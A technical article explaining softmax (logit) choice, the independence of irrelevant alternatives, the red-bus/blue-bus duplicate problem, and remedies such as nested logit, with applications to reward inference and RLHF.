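# When softmax choice fails: similar actions and the independence of irrelevant alternatives

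## Softmax choice and the problem of duplicates

Softmax choice turns the values of several options into probabilities of choosing them. Better options get more probability, and every option gets some. Economists use the rule to forecast how commuters will travel, and psychologists use it to describe people who usually, but not always, choose what they like best. Machine learning researchers use it to steer artificial agents and to infer what people want from what they do. Economists call the rule multinomial logit, and machine learning researchers often call it Boltzmann rationality, after the Boltzmann distribution in statistical mechanics. Its best-known weakness is that listing an option twice raises the total probability of choosing it. If a bus company paints half its buses a new colour and a planner lists the two colours as separate options, the predicted share of travellers who take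 the bus rises, even though nobody has gained a new way to travel.

### The formula and the odds

Write v(a) for the value of option a, and S for the choice set, meaning the options on offer in one decision. Softmax then gives option a the probability

P(a | S) = exp(β·v(a)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(β·v(b)) over every option b in S. The number β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the rule favours better options. At β = 0 choice is uniform, and as β grows choice approaches the best option. With two options whose values differ by 1, the better one gets 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. β means nothing apart from the scale of the values, though. As Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, points out, choice data identify only the product of the two: double every value, halve β, and all the probabilities stay where they were.

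In his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce built a theory of choice on one condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options someone adds or removes. Softmax meets it, because Z appears in both probabilities and cancels:

P(a | S) / P(b | S) = [exp(β·v(a)) / Z] / [exp(β·v(b)) / Z]

= exp(β·(v(a) − v(b))).

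The last line does not depend on the other options in S. Luce gave each option a positive weight and set its probability equal to its share of the total weight. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that his rule and multinomial logit are equivalent after a suitable transformation, which amounts to using exp(β·v(a)) as the weight. The condition restricts choice only when there are at least three options, since with two there is no third to add or remove.

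*Random utility models, assumptions, and estimation*, part of the manual for the statistics program Stata, gives a numerical example. People take the car twice as often as they walk, so the shares are 2/3 and 1/3. A bus service opens and attracts a quarter of all trips. Under IIA the car must remain twice as popular as walking, so the car's share falls to 1/2 and walking's to 1/4. Each has lost a quarter of its former share. Under IIA, a new option always takes the same fraction from every existing option. Whether this is a sensible forecast depends very much on the nature of the choices, as Rodríguez writes in lecture notes on logit models.

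There are still good reasons to want independence of irrelevant alternatives. ε-greedy, a common rule for artificial agents, lacks this property. It takes the best option most of the time and otherwise picks at random from the whole list. If it picks at random 10% of the time and has two options, a better than b, it chooses a 95% of the time and b 5%, odds of 19 to 1. If a third option c is better than both, the rule chooses a and b about 3.3% of the time each, so the odds between them become even, although neither has changed. Under softmax, adding c would not change those odds. Pitis sees this as an engineering advantage, because a designer can add or remove actions without recalibrating the agent's relative preferences among the rest.

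### Two buses, and two recordings of Beethoven

Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. Under softmax, these equal shares mean that driving and the red bus have equal value. The bus company then adds a blue bus with the same route, timetable and fare. All three options now have equal value, so softmax gives each a share of 1/3.

| | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
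| Before the blue bus | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| After, under softmax | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After, by common sense | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Softmax predicts that a third of the drivers will switch to the bus just because buses now come in two colours. We would expect the drivers to keep driving and the bus passengers to split evenly between the colours. But that would raise the odds of car to red bus from 1:1 to 2:1, which IIA rules out. Changing β doesn't help, because three options of equal value each get a probability of one third at every β.

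If a list contains n copies of an option with value v, their combined weight is n·exp(β·v), which equals exp(β·(v + ln(n)/β)). The copies together therefore act like one option whose value is higher by ln(n)/β. For ten copies, this means adding about 2.3/β to the value, so the distortion is large when β is small and shrinks as β grows.

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the objection in 1960, in a three-page review of Luce's book, using records rather than buses as his example. The options were a recording of the Debussy quartet and two recordings of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony under different conductors. Suppose a listener chooses Debussy over either Beethoven record with probability 3/5 and is indifferent between the two Beethovens. The odds are then 3 to 2 for Debussy against each of them. When all three records are available, IIA forces the proportions 3 : 2 : 2, so the probability of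 choosing Debussy falls to 3/7. Adding a second recording of the same symphony has made the listener more likely to choose Beethoven than Debussy.

Economists usually credit the bus version to Daniel McFadden, who worked on travel demand in the 1970s. Many later writers attribute it to Debreu; Blavatskyy (2023), for example, says Debreu's criticism came to be known as the red bus and blue bus problem. The two versions raise slightly different objections. The buses are duplicates, which the chooser treats as the same option, so a defender of Luce can easily reply that the same option shouldn't be listed twice. The Beethoven records are near-duplicates. Some listeners care who conducts, so merging the records ignores a real difference, while keeping them separate brings back the 3/7. The rule against listing an option twice doesn't specify how similar two options must be before they should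 be merged.

Debreu offered an argument but no data. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) write that he anticipated the best known of the systematic violations of Luce's model later found in empirical work. This violation is usually called the similarity effect, in which a new option takes more of its share from similar options than from dissimilar ones. Nested logit, a standard fix, groups similar options so that they compete mainly with each other.

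### A forecast, a policy and a fitted score

Softmax does three different jobs, and a duplicate does different damage in each.

When softmax fails as a model of people, it makes wrong predictions about their behaviour, and these can be checked. A planner who expects a third of drivers to switch to the blue bus can count cars. But a wrong forecast is not by itself evidence against IIA in particular, because people also depart from softmax for reasons unrelated to duplicates. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists framing effects and loss aversion among them. A fair test of IIA adds or removes an option and checks whether the odds between the others change.

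The same model of people matters most when a machine uses it in reverse, to infer rewards from behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe softmax as the most common model of imperfectly rational choice in machine learning and AI alignment. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan show that one method applies to many kinds of behaviour. The method treats whatever the person did as a softmax choice from some set of options, then uses Bayes' rule to shift belief towards the rewards that make this choice likely. The options are known when the person compares two robot movements, but when the person demonstrates a task, the researcher has to assume which trajectories the person could have demonstrated. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrongly assumed set may make the inference worse.

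Listing duplicate options can distort what a robot infers from a person's choice. Suppose a robot sees a commuter take the car and considers two hypotheses with β = 1: the commuter values the car and bus equally, or values the car 1 more. If the robot lists one bus, the probability of choosing the car is 0.50 under the first hypothesis and 0.73 under the second, a ratio of 1.46 in favour of the second. If it lists the bus twice, the probabilities are 0.33 and 0.58, and the ratio rises to 1.73. The robot therefore treats the same choice as stronger evidence that the commuter prefers the car when the bus is listed twice.

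People also probably don't choose from anything like the full list of trajectories. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that someone crossing a city chooses between walking, a taxi and public transport, rather than between all the paths they could physically take. A list of trajectories can contain many slightly different walks and only a few taxi rides, so softmax over that list would strongly favour walking even if every trajectory were equally rewarding.

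Designers use softmax for exploration, where an agent sometimes tries actions that look inferior in case they turn out well. Softmax is also the exact solution in entropy-regularised learning, where the agent maximises its expected value plus 1/β times the entropy of its choices (a measure of how evenly it spreads them). In both uses, softmax sets the agent's behaviour rather than predicting anyone's, so it fails by misplacing probability rather than by making wrong predictions. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally valuable responses, ten of which paraphrase one another. Softmax puts about 91% of the probability on the ten paraphrases and about 9% on the one response that differs.

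In that example the agent loses no expected value, since all eleven responses are equally good, but its choices are less varied and it misses what it might have learned by trying something different. When actions differ in value, duplicates can also lower expected value. With one good action worth 1 and one poor action worth 0, again at β = 1, the agent takes the good one 73% of the time. If there are ten identical poor actions instead of one, it takes the good one only 21% of the time.

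The remaining use of softmax is to infer values from recorded choices. An analyst looks for the values that make the records most probable under softmax. Developers train reward models, the networks that score an AI system's responses, this way on people's choices between responses. When people choose between two responses at a time, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. If softmax fails here, the inferred values can be wrong even when the model fits its data perfectly. Suppose commuters take the car half the time, whether one bus or two identical buses are running. From the days with one bus, the analyst infers that car and bus are worth the same. From the days with two, when the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the best-fitting values put the car ln(2)/β above either bus. Both fits reproduce their shares exactly, but they give the car different values relative to a bus, even though the commuters'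 preferences haven't changed.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers, uses softmax for all three jobs. Developers fit a reward model by assuming that the people judging choose by softmax. They then train the language model to score well, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, its starting distribution over responses. In Pitis's solution to that last step, each response's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(β·v), which is softmax with unequal starting weights. Fixing softmax in one job does not fix it in the others. Even with a flawless reward model, the trained policy could still put most of its probability on paraphrases.

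### Three conditions called independence

Luce's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) has the same name as a condition in voting theory and a similar name to the independence axiom for gambles. Papers mix these conditions up, and the differences affect what we can conclude from duplicate actions.

The economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 condition concerns rules that combine many people's rankings into one group ranking. It requires that the group's ranking of a against b depend only on how each member ranks a against b. It does not involve probabilities, and the list of candidates can stay fixed while opinions about the other candidates change. Suppose a points system gives 2 for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. Three voters rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a, so b beats a by 7 points to 6. If the two voters then move c to the bottom and rank b, a, c, a beats b by 8 to 7, although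 no voter has changed sides between a and b. This violates Arrow's condition, and Luce's does not apply. Arrow's problem arises in RLHF when developers combine the preferences of judges who disagree, and Pitis notes that it makes the problem with near-duplicates worse, but Debreu's example can arise even when one person chooses alone.

The Independence axiom of expected utility theory goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Under this axiom, someone who prefers a to b should also prefer a gamble that gives a with probability p, and otherwise c, to the same gamble with b in place of a. It follows that a gamble is worth the weighted average of its outcomes. An entropy-regularised agent satisfies Luce's IIA but violates Independence. At β = 1, it values a choice between two options worth 1 each at 1 + ln(2), about 1.69, whereas a coin toss between them is worth 1. Pitis reconciles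 the two axioms by applying Independence only to chance in the environment and IIA only to the agent's own choices, and interprets the extra 0.69 as the value of being able to choose. This interpretation is reasonable when the options differ but hard to accept when they are copies, because the agent then counts a duplicate of an option it already has as a gain.

Softmax satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues state. Cundy and Filan write that the Boltzmann (softmax) model violates IIA, and they credit the principle to Debreu, who criticized it. The mistake is easy to make because the blue bus is an irrelevant alternative in ordinary English, and adding it does change the car's share under softmax. But Luce's condition keeps the odds between two options fixed, not their shares. For the odds between the car and the red bus to stay the same when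 a copy of the bus is added, the car's share has to fall.

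## When the assumption holds and when it fails: the proofs

Luce's condition restricts choice probabilities but doesn't specify what kind of chooser would produce them. Economists and psychologists usually assume that the chooser adds a random term to the value of each option and takes the option with the highest total. This is called a random utility model, and the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed one in 1927. Whether such a chooser satisfies IIA depends on the shape of the random terms' distribution and on whether the terms of different options are correlated. For duplicate options, the correlation matters much more than the shape.

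### Random terms and the Gumbel distribution

The chooser takes the option a with the largest v(a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is the option's random term. The random terms can describe one person whose tastes vary from day to day, or many people whose tastes differ but stay fixed. McFadden (1976) points out in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that these two readings are formally equivalent, so economists can use Thurstone's model without assuming that any one person's tastes vary.

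Suppose the terms are independent and all follow the Gumbel distribution:

P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−β·x)).

Its density is a lopsided bell with a long right tail. The standard deviation is about 1.28/β, so a higher β means less noise. Older papers call it the double exponential distribution, and McFadden calls it Weibull, a name most statisticians now use for a different distribution.

With Gumbel terms, the choice probabilities are exactly softmax. We can picture each option as having an alarm that goes off at a random moment, at an average rate of exp(β·v(a)), with the chooser taking the option whose alarm goes off first. This is the same model because exp(−β·(v(a) + ε(a))) has the same distribution as the waiting time for a's alarm, and the highest total corresponds to the shortest wait. The chance that a's alarm is first equals its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax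 formula. A new option adds an alarm but doesn't change the other rates, so the odds between the old options stay the same. The blue bus causes a problem because its alarm is independent of the red bus's, so adding it raises the chance that some bus's alarm goes off first.

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits this result to Holman and Marley and proves the converse. If the random terms are independent and identically distributed and there are at least three options, IIA holds for every set of values only if the terms are Gumbel. Yellott and McFadden had each proved weaker versions earlier that required extra technical assumptions about the distribution. McFadden published his in 1974 under the title of an earlier working paper, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1972).

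Yellott's proof starts from the fact that only differences between random terms affect a choice. With three options, two differences, for instance ε(b) − ε(a) and ε(c) − ε(a), determine the third, and the choice probabilities fix their joint distribution. He then shows that, for a large class of distributions that includes the Gumbel, this joint distribution determines the distribution of a single term, apart from its location and scale. Any model that reproduces the Gumbel model's choice probabilities among three options must therefore also have Gumbel terms.

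So a chooser with independent normal terms violates IIA, though usually not by much. Suppose the car beats either bus in two-thirds of paired choices. When both buses run, IIA gives the car 50% of choices. Three independent normal terms give it 51.6%, a difference few surveys could detect.

Distributions with other shapes can violate the assumption more severely, even when no two options are alike. Pitis gives an example using Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one plausible value for each action and takes the action with the highest draw. Suppose a is worth 2 or 5 and b is worth 0 or 4, with equal chances and independent draws. Then a wins in three of the four combinations, so its odds against b are 3 to 1. Now add c, which is always worth 3. When a is worth 2 and b is worth 0, c wins instead of a, so the odds of a against b fall to 2 to 1.

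The Gumbel distribution's lopsidedness also means that someone who satisfies IIA when picking the best option will generally violate it when picking the worst, if the random terms are the same in both tasks. Luce proved this in 1959, and Yellott later explained it. Suppose three options have softmax weights 2, 1 and 1. When the first option is paired with either of the others, the odds that it is picked as the worse one are 1 to 2. When all three are available, its odds of being picked as the worst against either of the others change to 2 to 5. Both tasks satisfy IIA only when all the options are equally good.

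### Two buses with correlated terms

The assumption that the random terms are independent fails for the two buses. If a commuter can't find parking one morning, both buses look better. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, described IIA as "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a way to estimate a model in which the random terms can be correlated.

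Normal terms make the effect of correlation easy to calculate. Let the car, the red bus and the blue bus have equal values. Give each a normal random term with mean 0 and variance 1, let the two buses' terms have correlation ρ, and let the car's term be independent of both. The commuter drives if both of these differences are positive:

D₁ = ε(car) − ε(red)

D₂ = ε(car) − ε(blue)

Each difference has variance 2. Their covariance is 1 + ρ, because the car's term contributes 1 and the buses' terms contribute ρ. The correlation between D₁ and D₂ is therefore (1 + ρ)/2. For two normal variables with mean 0 and correlation r, the chance that both are positive is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π), so

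P(car) = 1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / (2π).

| Correlation between the buses | Car | Each bus | Odds of car to red bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.00 |

At ρ = 0 the model matches softmax. As ρ approaches 1, the car's share approaches the common-sense answer of one half. In the limit the two buses always tie, and we assume the commuter picks one at random.

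As the correlation between the buses rises, the car's share climbs from 0.33 toward 0.50, slowly at first and then steeply. A correlation of 0.5 covers less than a third of that distance, and at a correlation of 0.99 the share is still only 0.48. It stays below 0.50 because any small independent difference between the buses gives the bus passenger two draws instead of one, and the better of two draws is on average better than a single draw. So in this model a near-duplicate can still take a noticeable share from an unlike option, even if it takes most of its share from the option it resembles.

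Correlation between the terms affects choices only when it is uneven. If all three terms are equally correlated with one another, we can write each as a common part plus an independent part. The common part, such as a commuter's hatred of all travel on Mondays, changes every total by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which is highest. Yellott uses this argument to show that equally correlated normal terms give exactly the same choice probabilities as independent ones. A hatred of buses on Mondays does threaten IIA, because it lowers the totals for buses but not for other travel.

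### What paired choices leave open

In every row of that table, a commuter offered only two of the three options chooses each with probability 1/2. Softmax would therefore fit data from all three pairs perfectly whether the correlation was 0 or 0.99, but its forecast for the car when all three options are available would be right at 0 and badly wrong at 0.99.

Choices between pairs of options can sometimes refute IIA. If the odds of a to b are 2 to 1 and the odds of b to c are 2 to 1, IIA requires odds of 4 to 1 for a over c, because the odds among all three options must agree with the odds in every pair. If people instead split evenly between a and c, no set of three-way probabilities can satisfy IIA. But passing this check is only weak evidence for IIA. In the example of the car and two buses, every pair splits evenly, which passes the check, yet IIA fails when the commuter is offered all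 three.

Yellott gives two more reasons for caution. Luce had already shown in 1959 that his model and Thurstone's normal model make nearly the same predictions for pairs. In 1969 Richard Dawkins published a threshold model and a good deal of paired-choice data, which his, Luce's and Thurstone's models fit about equally well. Yet with three options, Dawkins's model disagrees with every random utility model of the kind Yellott studied. Some distributions other than the Gumbel also give exactly the Bradley–Terry probabilities for all pairs but depart from Luce's rule for triples, though Yellott concedes that nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on them.

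### Pitis's axioms

Random utility models explain softmax choice as the result of noise. Pitis wanted to justify softmax for artificial agents, whose designers can choose any rule, and he derives it from requirements on what an agent should do. His theorem, in a paper for the Reinforcement Learning Conference of August 2026, concerns an agent that acts over many steps in a partly random environment. The theorem rests on four axioms, two of which have two parts.

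1. Expected utility: the agent ranks gambles over fixed plans by their expected value. A fixed plan says exactly what to do in every situation, so all the chance comes from the environment.
2. Dynamic consistency: if two plans start with the same action, the agent ranks them by what it expects to follow.
3. IIA. *Policy IIA* requires that the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their values. *Value IIA* requires that the probability of an action depend only on how much value the menu would lose without it.
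4. Monotonicity: a better action gets a higher probability, and raising the value of an action never lowers the value of the menu.

Pitis also assumes that the agent averages over chance in the usual way when chance leads to a new choice. With at least three actions, an agent then satisfies the axioms if and only if, for some β above 0, it chooses by softmax and values each menu at

V = (1/β) · ln(sum of exp(β·v(b)) over all actions b).

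This is the expected value of the choice plus 1/β times its entropy, the same bonus that entropy-regularised learning adds by hand.

Under Policy IIA, the odds between two actions depend only on the difference d between their values, so we can write the odds as ψ(d). Suppose a's value exceeds b's by d₁, and b's exceeds c's by d₂. The odds of a to c equal the odds of a to b times the odds of b to c, so ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁)·ψ(d₂). If a gap of 1 gives odds of 3 to 1, a gap of 2 gives 9 to 1 and a gap of 3 gives 27 to 1. The only increasing functions that satisfy this equation are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(β·d), and in this example β = ln(3), or about 1.1. With only two actions, there is no third action to compare them with, and any increasing function of the difference would work. The argument goes back to Luce, although Pitis's condition is slightly stronger than Luce's because it also requires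 the odds to stay the same when both values rise by the same amount.

Softmax as a rule for choosing needs nothing more than Policy IIA and the first half of monotonicity. Value IIA is there to obtain the entropy bonus. Write f(p) for the value a menu loses when it loses an action of probability p. Pitis works out what f must be by building up a menu of three actions in two different orders and requiring the same total value at the end. Together with a similar equation for two actions, this leaves only

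f(p) = −ln(1 − p)/β.

At β = 1, losing an action with probability 1/3 costs 0.41, and losing one with probability 1/2 costs 0.69.

Pitis acknowledges that Value IIA is a strong assumption and that his result depends heavily on it. He offers two substitutes. One is that a small rise in an action's value should raise the menu's value in proportion to the action's probability. The other is that the value of a menu has a particular additive form. Given the remaining assumptions, both are equivalent to Value IIA, so they won't persuade anyone who doubts it.

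The two buses give a reason to doubt value IIA. If a car and two identical buses, one red and one blue, all have equal value, softmax gives each probability 1/3. Value IIA then implies that, at β = 1, losing the blue bus reduces value by 0.41, the same as losing the car. But the traveller could still take the red bus after losing the blue one, whereas losing the car would remove the only way to drive.

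We can keep softmax choice and drop Value IIA, for instance by valuing a menu at the probability-weighted average of its actions' values. If every action is worth 1, the menu is then worth 1 however many copies it has, so removing a copy doesn't change its value. But adding an action worth 0 to a menu with one action worth 1 lowers the average from 1 to 0.73 at β = 1, so the extra option makes the agent worse off. The entropy bonus prevents this, raising the menu's value from 1 to 1.31 instead, but it raises the value for every added action, even when the action is a copy.

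Pitis is clear that the softmax theorem is conditional. He finds IIA compelling when actions are independent, but says designers should not use the softmax form when correlated actions invalidate it, as in his example of eleven responses, ten of them paraphrases. The axioms don't help anyone recognise such a case, because they apply to any list of actions with values, including one with duplicates. Someone has to decide what counts as a separate action before applying the theorem. Pitis also leaves open why an agent should value having a choice at all, which the theorem assumes.

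### Four situations in which IIA fails

**Shared random terms.** Suppose a commuter takes the bus when it rains and drives when it is dry, and it rains on half the days. When only a red bus runs, she makes half her trips by car and half by bus. If a blue bus is added on the same route, the rain is a random term that both buses share. She still drives on dry days, and on wet days she takes whichever bus comes first. If each bus is equally likely to come first, the odds of car to red bus rise from 1:1 to 2:1.

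**A population of mixed tastes.** IIA can fail for a group even when every member satisfies it. Suppose half the commuters in a town choose the car over the bus with odds of 9 to 1, and the other half choose the bus with the same odds. With one bus, the car's share is 50%. Now add an identical bus, and suppose each commuter follows softmax with the second bus as a separate option. The car lovers now drive 82% of the time and the bus lovers 5%, so the car's share is 44% and each bus has 28%. The group's odds of choosing the car over the original bus have risen from 1:1 to about 1.5:1, although each commuter's odds are unchanged. An analyst who could tell the two groups apart could fit softmax to each and would find no violation, so whether IIA appears to hold depends partly on what the analyst has measured.

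In a related example from McFadden, people divide evenly between a pony and a bicycle, mostly because some want an animal and others want a machine. Adding a second bicycle in a different colour hardly affects that division, so the pony should keep about half of the choices.

He then asks whether another formula that uses only each option's average value could do better than softmax. No such formula can, because all three paired choices are even, so the pony and both bicycles must have the same average value, and the formula must give each of them a third. Replacing the exponential with another function therefore doesn't help. A working model needs information about which options resemble each other.

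**Actions with the same consequences.** The assumption can fail even without noise or differences in taste. Suppose a video game lets an agent jump or duck, and the two moves are equally good. If two buttons make the character jump and one makes it duck, softmax over buttons produces a jump two-thirds of the time, while softmax over moves produces one half the time. The second jump button changes how often the agent jumps, even though it adds no new move.

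When people choose a category before choosing an option, IIA can hold within a category but fail between categories. Suppose a diner tosses a coin to decide between Italian and Japanese food, then picks a restaurant of that kind at random. If the town has two Italian restaurants and one Japanese, the Japanese restaurant gets half of her visits and each Italian one gets a quarter. When a second Japanese restaurant opens, each of the four gets a quarter. The odds of her choosing the first Japanese restaurant over either Italian one fall from 2:1 to 1:1, which violates IIA. The odds between the two Italian restaurants stay even, as IIA requires.

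Equal value alone does not cause this failure. Suppose Lisbon, Oslo and Cairo are equally attractive places for a holiday. Adding Cairo to a choice between Lisbon and Oslo reduces Lisbon's softmax probability from 1/2 to 1/3. That is reasonable as long as people who choose Cairo would otherwise have been equally likely to choose Lisbon or Oslo. It is also reasonable for an agent that knows all three values exactly, because these are three different things to do. A program that merged options whenever their values were equal would wrongly treat Oslo and Cairo as one destination.

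Surface resemblance can also lead to the opposite mistake, merging actions that mean different things. For example, two instructions to a nurse may be identical except for the word "not".

### How far copies move the odds

In softmax choice, n copies of an option act like one option whose value is higher by ln(n)/β. The copies therefore add ln(n) to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that the chooser takes one of them, regardless of the option's value, the other options or β. Ten copies have the same effect as raising the option's value by 2.3 at β = 1 or by 0.23 at β = 10.

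A high β keeps a good option more likely than many copies of a worse one only if its advantage is large compared with 1/β. If the good option is better by g, the copies' combined probability exceeds its probability once there are more than exp(β·g) copies. With g = 1, this takes 3 copies at β = 1 and 22,027 at β = 10. With g = 0.1 and β = 10, it takes 3 again.

Near-duplicates usually get a smaller bonus than exact copies, because the worse versions add less weight. If an option has ten versions, each worth 0.1 less than the one before, then at β = 1 the group counts as one option worth 1.9 more than its best version, not far below the 2.3 for exact copies. At β = 10 the bonus is about 0.05, compared with 0.23 for exact copies, because softmax puts most of the group's probability on the best version.

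The Gumbel distribution gives the same result in another way. The largest of n independent Gumbel terms also has a Gumbel distribution, shifted up by ln(n)/β. The bonus is therefore exactly what a chooser would gain from n independent chances to like the same thing. This may be the right description of some choosers. A program that estimates each entry on a list separately, with independent errors, will pick an item more often when it is listed ten times. The description doesn't fit a commuter, who doesn't form a separate opinion of the bus for each colour it might be painted.

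If every option has the same number of copies, the bonuses cancel. Yellott used this to argue for Luce's rule. He imagined offering someone a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then k identical servings of each. The chance of choosing coffee should be the same in both cases. Yellott proved that, with independent and identically distributed random terms, this holds for every k and every set of values only if the terms are Gumbel. If the terms have fixed upper and lower limits, for example, then with enough servings the person almost always chooses the highest-valued drink.

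The result depends on giving every cup of coffee its own independent random term, which is the assumption the two-bus example casts doubt on. If the cups are identical to the drinker, their terms are identical too, so extra cups change nothing and any distribution passes the test. The coffee example therefore gives less support to the Gumbel distribution, and to softmax, than it seems to.

Duplicates can also change the behaviour of people who never see the list. In game theory, a logit quantal response equilibrium has every player choosing by softmax, using the expected payoffs that result from the other players' choice probabilities. In one simple game, two players each choose heads or tails. The row player wins 1 if the choices match, the column player wins 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. By symmetry, both play heads half the time in equilibrium at every β.

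Now write "heads" twice on the row player's list of strategies. If x is the row player's total probability of heads and y is the column player's, equilibrium requires

x/(1 − x) = 2·exp(β·(2y − 1))

y/(1 − y) = exp(β·(1 − 2x)).

At β = 1 the solution is about x = 0.64 and y = 0.43. The row player chooses heads too often, the column player responds by choosing tails more often, and the column player now wins 52% of the games. In a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, the row player would still choose the two versions of heads with a total probability of one half, and the column player would still choose heads with probability one half.

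## Choice models that let similar options share probability

Any fix for softmax requires information about which options are similar. Nested logit represents this information as a list of groups, probit as a set of correlations, and the attribute rule as a list of features. Specifying it correctly is often harder than calculating the probabilities.

### Nested logit

McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (1978) studied how households choose a home. Two houses in the same community share neighbours, services and much else that surveys don't record, so a household that likes one for unrecorded reasons will tend to like the other. Nested logit groups such options into a "nest" and calculates the choice probabilities in three steps.

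1. Within a nest N, choice is softmax with inverse temperature β, which may differ from nest to nest:
 P(a | N) = exp(β·v(a)) / (sum of exp(β·v(b)) over every b in N).
2. The nest as a whole has the value
 V(N) = (1/β) · ln(sum of exp(β·v(b)) over every b in N).
3. Choice between nests is softmax on these values, with a separate inverse temperature μ:
 P(N) = exp(μ·V(N)) / (sum of exp(μ·V(M)) over every nest M).

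The probability of option a in nest N is P(N)·P(a | N). The model can hold even if people don't choose a nest first and then an option within it. McFadden showed that the same probabilities arise from a random utility model whose random terms are correlated inside each nest, whenever the ratio μ/β lies between 0 and 1.

If we call that ratio k, the three steps reduce to plain softmax when k = 1. If a nest contains n copies of an option with value v, the nest's value is v + ln(n)/β, and multiplying by μ gives μ·v + k·ln(n). The n copies therefore add k·ln(n) to the log-odds under nested logit, compared with ln(n) under softmax, so they count as n^k options.

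We can now return to the language model that chooses among ten paraphrases and one distinct response, all equally valuable. With the paraphrases in one nest and the distinct response in another, the paraphrases get a total probability of

10^k / (10^k + 1).

This is 91% at k = 1, 76% at k = 0.5, and approaches 50% as k goes to 0. Pitis recommends nested logit for this case.

For the two buses, *Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis* gives the distribution of the random terms behind the model. With μ = 1, the chance that the red bus's term is below x and the blue bus's is below y is

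exp(−(exp(−x/k) + exp(−y/k))^k).

At k = 1 this splits into two independent Gumbel terms, and *Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis* uses 1 − k to measure how strongly the terms are correlated. The ordinary correlation coefficient is 1 − k², so k = 0.5 means a correlation of 0.75. Nested logit then gives the car 41% of trips, and normal terms with the same correlation give it 42%, so the shape of the distribution hardly matters here, as with independent terms.

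Nested logit also changes how much a copy adds to the value of having a choice. An agent that chooses this way maximises its expected value plus 1/μ times the entropy of its choice between nests and 1/β times the entropy of its choice within a nest. With a car, two identical buses, μ = 1 and k = 0.5, losing the blue bus lowers this total by 0.19 and losing the car lowers it by 0.53. Under softmax, either loss lowers it by 0.41, which was the reason to doubt Value IIA. As k falls towards 0, with μ still at 1, the reduction from losing the blue bus also falls towards 0.

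### Finding k and drawing the nests

Analysts can estimate k from people's choices. McFadden reports a study by Steven Lerman of how households in Washington, D.C. chose among census tracts, each of which contains many homes. If homes in a tract were independent options, k would be 1, and a tract with twice as many homes would have twice the odds, other things being equal. If households saw all the homes in a tract as the same, k would be 0 and the tract's size would not matter. Lerman estimated k at 0.492, with a standard error of 0.094, so doubling a tract's homes multiplied its odds by about 1.4. The estimate is more than five standard errors from both 0 and 1, so neither assumption would have been right.

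Choices between pairs can also provide information about k, but only if similar options differ in value. Suppose a commuter chooses the car and a fast bus equally often, and chooses the car over a slow bus with odds of 2 to 1. Under softmax, the odds of choosing the fast bus over the slow one must then also be 2 to 1. Under nested logit with k = 0.5, they are 4 to 1, because the two buses share most of the other influences on the commuter's choice, so their difference in speed has more effect.

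The analyst has to assign options to nests before estimating k, and a wrong assignment can undo the correction for similar options. The next table gives the total probability of the ten paraphrases under three groupings. The second grouping might come from a program that wrongly classifies the first five paraphrases as different in meaning from the last five.

| Nests | k = 1 | k = 0.5 | k near 0 |
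|---|---|---|---|
| Ten paraphrases together, distinct response apart | 91% | 76% | 50% |
| Paraphrases in two nests of five, distinct response apart | 91% | 82% | 67% |
| All eleven responses in one nest | 91% | 91% | 91% |

Grouping options that are really different causes the opposite error, giving them too little probability. If each of the ten responses gave a different correct answer but a program nested them because they shared a topic, with k near 0 the eleventh response would get half the probability and each of the ten only 5%.

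An estimate of k above 1 is often a sign that the nests are badly drawn. If k = 2 and the car's weight is ten times that of either bus, adding the blue bus raises the red bus's share from 9% to 14%. This can't happen in a random utility model, where a new option can only take choices away from the old ones.

IIA still holds within each nest, even when the nests are the right ones. If a local bus, an express bus and a tram share a nest, improving the tram takes the same fraction of passengers from both buses, although express passengers may be more willing to switch. TFResource's *Nested Logit Model* notes that every pair of options in a nest must compete equally strongly, and *The Generalized Nested Logit Model* warns that this restriction may be unrealistic in important cases.

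Some options belong in two nests. A commuter who drives to a station and then takes the train can be held up by both traffic and train delays. McFadden's general formula allows nests to overlap, and later "cross-nested" models divide each option among several nests in fixed proportions. These models suit departure times, because leaving at 8:15 resembles leaving at 8:00 or 8:30 more than those two resemble each other. The analyst has to find the proportions as well as the nests.

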